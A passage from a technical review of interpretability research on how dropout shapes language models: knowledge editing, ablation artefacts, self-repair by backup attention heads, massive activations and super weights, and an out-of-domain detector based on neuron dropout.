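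- **MEND** starts from the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact would use. A small additional network converts this gradient into a weight change that should install the new fact and leave unrelated answers alone.
- **ReFT** leaves the weights unchanged. It learns adjustments to the hidden vectors of the first and last tokens at four layers, with each adjustment confined to four directions.

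After enough pretraining, MEND succeeded more often in the models without dropout, and the difference was consistent across five random seeds. ReFT showed no significant difference.

Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of a fact, which would make the fact harder to edit. This could also explain the ReFT result. An adjustment to the hidden vector can override the old answer after all the copies have contributed to the vector, so the number of copies would matter less. Their own explanation is that ReFT works in separate subspaces and so depends less on how far apart the model stores its knowledge.

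The copies remain a hypothesis because nobody counted them. The models without dropout also predicted text better, which alone might give MEND more useful gradients. A stricter test would compare the models at equal loss, using an earlier checkpoint of the one without dropout, and count how many neurons must be removed before each model loses a fact.

### Zero as an unfamiliar input

Dropout also affects what an ablation measures. In a network that dropout has adapted to missing units, ablating one mostly measures the effect of losing its information. Without dropout, later layers may never have received a zero from that unit alongside the layer's other activations. In that case, the ablation score also includes their response to an unfamiliar input.

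Where dropout is applied determines which ablations a model is exposed to during training. The original transformer's scheme never switches off a single feed-forward neuron or a whole attention head, so even a model trained with this form of dropout has not been exposed to either ablation.

An unfamiliar input can also make a component look less important than it is. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, traced one such effect to the final normalization layer, which divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its length. Removing an attention head often shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything left in the stream is scaled up. If no other component responds, the score of the correct next token changes by

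(S/S′ − 1) × (original score) + (S/S′) × (change in the head's own contribution)

Suppose the original score is 15 and the head contributes 0.5 of it. If S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head changes the score to 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79. The score drops by only 0.21, so the head looks less than half as important as it is. If S/S′ is 1.05, the score rises by 0.225 to 15.225, so the head looks harmful even though it contributes positively.

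Rushing and Nanda measured this ratio for one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. The ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, on 99% when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zero. They recommend either not replacing outputs with zero or holding the normalization fixed. Using outputs from other text is also fairer for comparing models trained with and without dropout, because neither kind was trained with such replacements.

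### Self-repair in GPT-2

Ablation can also understate a component's importance because later components compensate for its loss, an effect called self-repair. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found self-repair while studying how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three attention heads, called name movers, copy "Mary" to the output. The researchers measured how far the correct name's score exceeded the other name's.

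Knocking out all three heads reduced this margin by only 5%, because other heads began to do the copying. Wang and colleagues called the eight most influential of these heads backup name movers. They hypothesised that dropout had trained the model to withstand faulty parts.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the handover in the same model. Removing the name movers lowered the margin from 2.57 to 2.29, while the contribution of the backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Also holding the backup heads at their original outputs lowered the margin by a further 0.57, so the change in these heads supported the model's answer.

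Whether dropout could have produced these backups depends on where it acted. If GPT-2's training masked attention weights at a rate of 0.1, a head that mainly reads one token would have lost access to that token in a tenth of training steps. With three such heads, at least one would have lost access 27% of the time, and all three 0.1% of the time. This would have favoured heads that can partly fill in for one another, although training would rarely have caused a loss as large as the knockout.

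Backup heads also differ from the load-sharing units that dropout favours in linear networks. Those units are all active from the start, whereas a backup head has to respond to the loss of another head.

### Self-repair without dropout

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without any form of dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured how the contributions of later layers changed.

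In the examples, a later attention layer increased its contribution to the model's top answer. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower that answer's score, lowered it less. Together, these effects restored about 70% of the lost score in the middle layers, where they were strongest.

McGrath and colleagues say that finding self-repair in a model trained without dropout disproves the dropout hypothesis. The finding shows that self-repair can arise without dropout, but it doesn't rule out a role for dropout in GPT-2, where it could still have increased the amount of repair or influenced which heads became backups. McGrath and colleagues also conjecture that training might sometimes break components by accident, a kind of "natural dropout" that would make robustness useful.

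Rushing and Nanda extended the evidence for self-repair to single attention heads and ordinary text, in models including GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, both in models trained with dropout and in models trained without it. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token.

Some of this repair requires no backups. In the later layers, the normalization effect made up for roughly 30% of a head's contribution. Another part comes from components that partly cancel earlier ones. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3.

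McDougall, Conmy and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in GPT-2 small (*Copy Suppression*, 2023). After the name movers were removed, two heads that normally lower the scores of names the model already predicts accounted for 39% of the self-repair. Such heads can help with ordinary prediction, so the model need not have learned them as protection against damage.

### What self-repair means for single neurons

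Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often did much of the repair in the examples they examined. For one head in LLaMA-7B, the final-layer neuron that contributed most to the repair, out of 11,008, made up for at least 10% of the head's contribution in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved changed with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. A neuron's importance can therefore depend on both the text and which other components are intact.

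Gong and colleagues show that a completely dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant component as long as the main components are working. They therefore measure the effect of ablating each candidate in the intact model and again after removing the main components, then rank candidates by how much the effect increases.

They scored each ranking by its AUC, the chance that it places a random backup head above a random other head. Their method scored 0.94 in GPT-2 small, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. Holding the normalization fixed raised their method's score to 0.98, so the backups were not an artefact of rescaling.

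Gong and colleagues also tested heads that continue repeated patterns in eight other models. The heads chosen by their method accounted for the models' response to damage better than random heads did in all eight models, but better than the next-strongest heads of the same type did in only five. Researchers should therefore check for compensation in models trained without dropout too, but should not assume that every type of head has special backups.

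### Extreme reliance on a few coordinates

*BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) found that BERT-base depends heavily on two of its 768 coordinates, even though training with dropout might be expected to prevent this. The two coordinates have unusually large scales and offsets in the normalization step that ends each layer. Setting these scales and offsets to zero in all 12 layers, 48 numbers in total, raised the model's loss from 2.30 to 4.53, while zeroing 48 such numbers at random raised it only to 2.31. In RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, the same kind of change raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85.

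BERT's dropout gave little protection against this ablation. Its masks act on the output of each sublayer before the normalization step, so they never zero the normalized outputs that Kovaleva and colleagues changed. Even if they did, independent masks at a rate of 0.1 would remove a given coordinate from all 12 layers with a probability of only 10⁻¹².

The timing of the ablation also mattered. Removing both coordinates after fine-tuning lowered the score on a sentence similarity test by 44 points, but removing them beforehand lowered it by only 1.6, because the model could adapt to their absence during fine-tuning.

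The effect was weaker in GPT-2, which was also trained with dropout. In a version with 770 million parameters, disabling one coordinate raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but disabling six raised perplexity more than 300-fold. Kovaleva and colleagues attribute GPT-2's greater robustness to its size.

Models that probably had no dropout in pretraining can be just as fragile. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few activations can be up to 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B, these large activations occur in two fixed coordinates of the residual stream, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Their values hardly depend on the input, so they act as constant offsets. They also draw attention towards those tokens.

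*House of Cards* (2024) traces these massive activations to the hidden units of a feed-forward layer. Ablating those units could therefore severely damage the model, even though their values carry almost no information about the text. A researcher who ranks neurons by ablation damage might find these first and mistake them for important features.

The damage also varies greatly among recent models. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), setting the massive activations to zero raised LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity to over 7,500 on three text datasets, while LLaMA-3.2-3B's stayed below 13. Such a large difference within one model family suggests that other details of design and training matter a great deal.

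Something similar is true of super weights, single weights whose removal badly damages a model. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms that they are critical in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, but removing the largest weights from Gemma-2-9B-it did no harm. Gemma may still have super weights, because size alone does not identify them. OLMo-1B's largest weights are smaller than those of Qwen2.5-1.5B, another model in the study.

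Extreme reliance therefore occurs with and without dropout. In the comparison by He and colleagues, dropout made activity in the residual stream less concentrated. This suggests that dropout can reduce extreme reliance, but it does not always prevent it, as BERT shows.

### Dropping neurons to detect unfamiliar questions

Researchers can also switch off neurons in a trained model to learn about its inputs. In *Polysemantic Dropout*, Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025) used this to detect questions outside a model's speciality. They tested two medical models based on LLaMA 2, one for eye care and one for mental health. They expected the models to store familiar topics more redundantly, citing Marshall and Kirchner's coding-theory account of redundancy.

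For each question, the researchers switched off up to 30 of the most active neurons in a layer, five at a time, until another language model judged that the answer had changed. The model's dropout tolerance for that question is the fraction of the layer's neurons switched off by then. They compared this tolerance with the tolerance for familiar questions, repeated the test in three layers and averaged the results. If the average was low enough, they flagged the question as unfamiliar.

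The combined method had AUCs of 0.83 and 0.91 on two sets of unfamiliar questions for the eye-care model, and 0.95 and 0.96 for the mental-health model. These results are weaker evidence that tolerance reflects familiarity than they appear, because the raw tolerance scores of single layers in the eye-care model had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.58, close to chance.

Comparing each score with those for familiar questions raised the AUC in every layer, by up to 0.29. This comparison mostly preserves the order of the scores, so it should have raised the AUC only slightly. Some of the gain may come from questions whose answers never changed, which the method treats separately.

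The question format could also have influenced the results. Gupta and colleagues found that answers to multiple-choice questions changed more easily than answers to open-ended questions, and one of the two unfamiliar sets was entirely multiple-choice. They did not measure how redundantly the models stored information about any topic.

The results do show that these models are sensitive to losing active neurons. Switching off up to 30 neurons, less than 1% of a layer, changed 91% of the eye-care model's answers to familiar questions when the neurons were in layer 7 and 56% when they were in layer 22. Random dropout would rarely remove so many of the most active neurons at once, so the test resembles targeted ablation more than dropout training.

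### Comparisons that need a matched control

To isolate the effect of dropout, researchers need models that differ only in whether training used it. The editing experiment meets this condition, as do the kurtosis comparison by He and colleagues and the removal of single experts by Jha and colleagues. The other evidence on language models in this section does not:

| Evidence | Models with dropout | Models without it, or probably without it | Other differences |
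|---|---|---|---|
| Self-repair | GPT-2 | Pythia, LLaMA, the 7-billion-parameter model of McGrath and colleagues | Size, training text, architecture; in some cases the task and the part ablated |
| Outlier coordinates, massive activations and super weights | BERT, GPT-2 | LLaMA, OLMo | Size, training task, position of normalization, what was ablated |
| Concepts read from signs | None | Qwen, Gemma, Mistral | No comparison |
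| Tolerance to dropped neurons | None | Medical models based on LLaMA 2 | No comparison; fine-tuning may have used dropout |

Liu and colleagues released their pretrained models, which include versions of BERT and Pythia with and without dropout. Researchers could compare checkpoints with equal loss from the two versions, measuring self-repair and the damage from removing outlier coordinates. If other heads compensated for more of a removed head's contribution in the dropout version, that would be good evidence that dropout strengthens self-repair, even though self-repair can occur without it.
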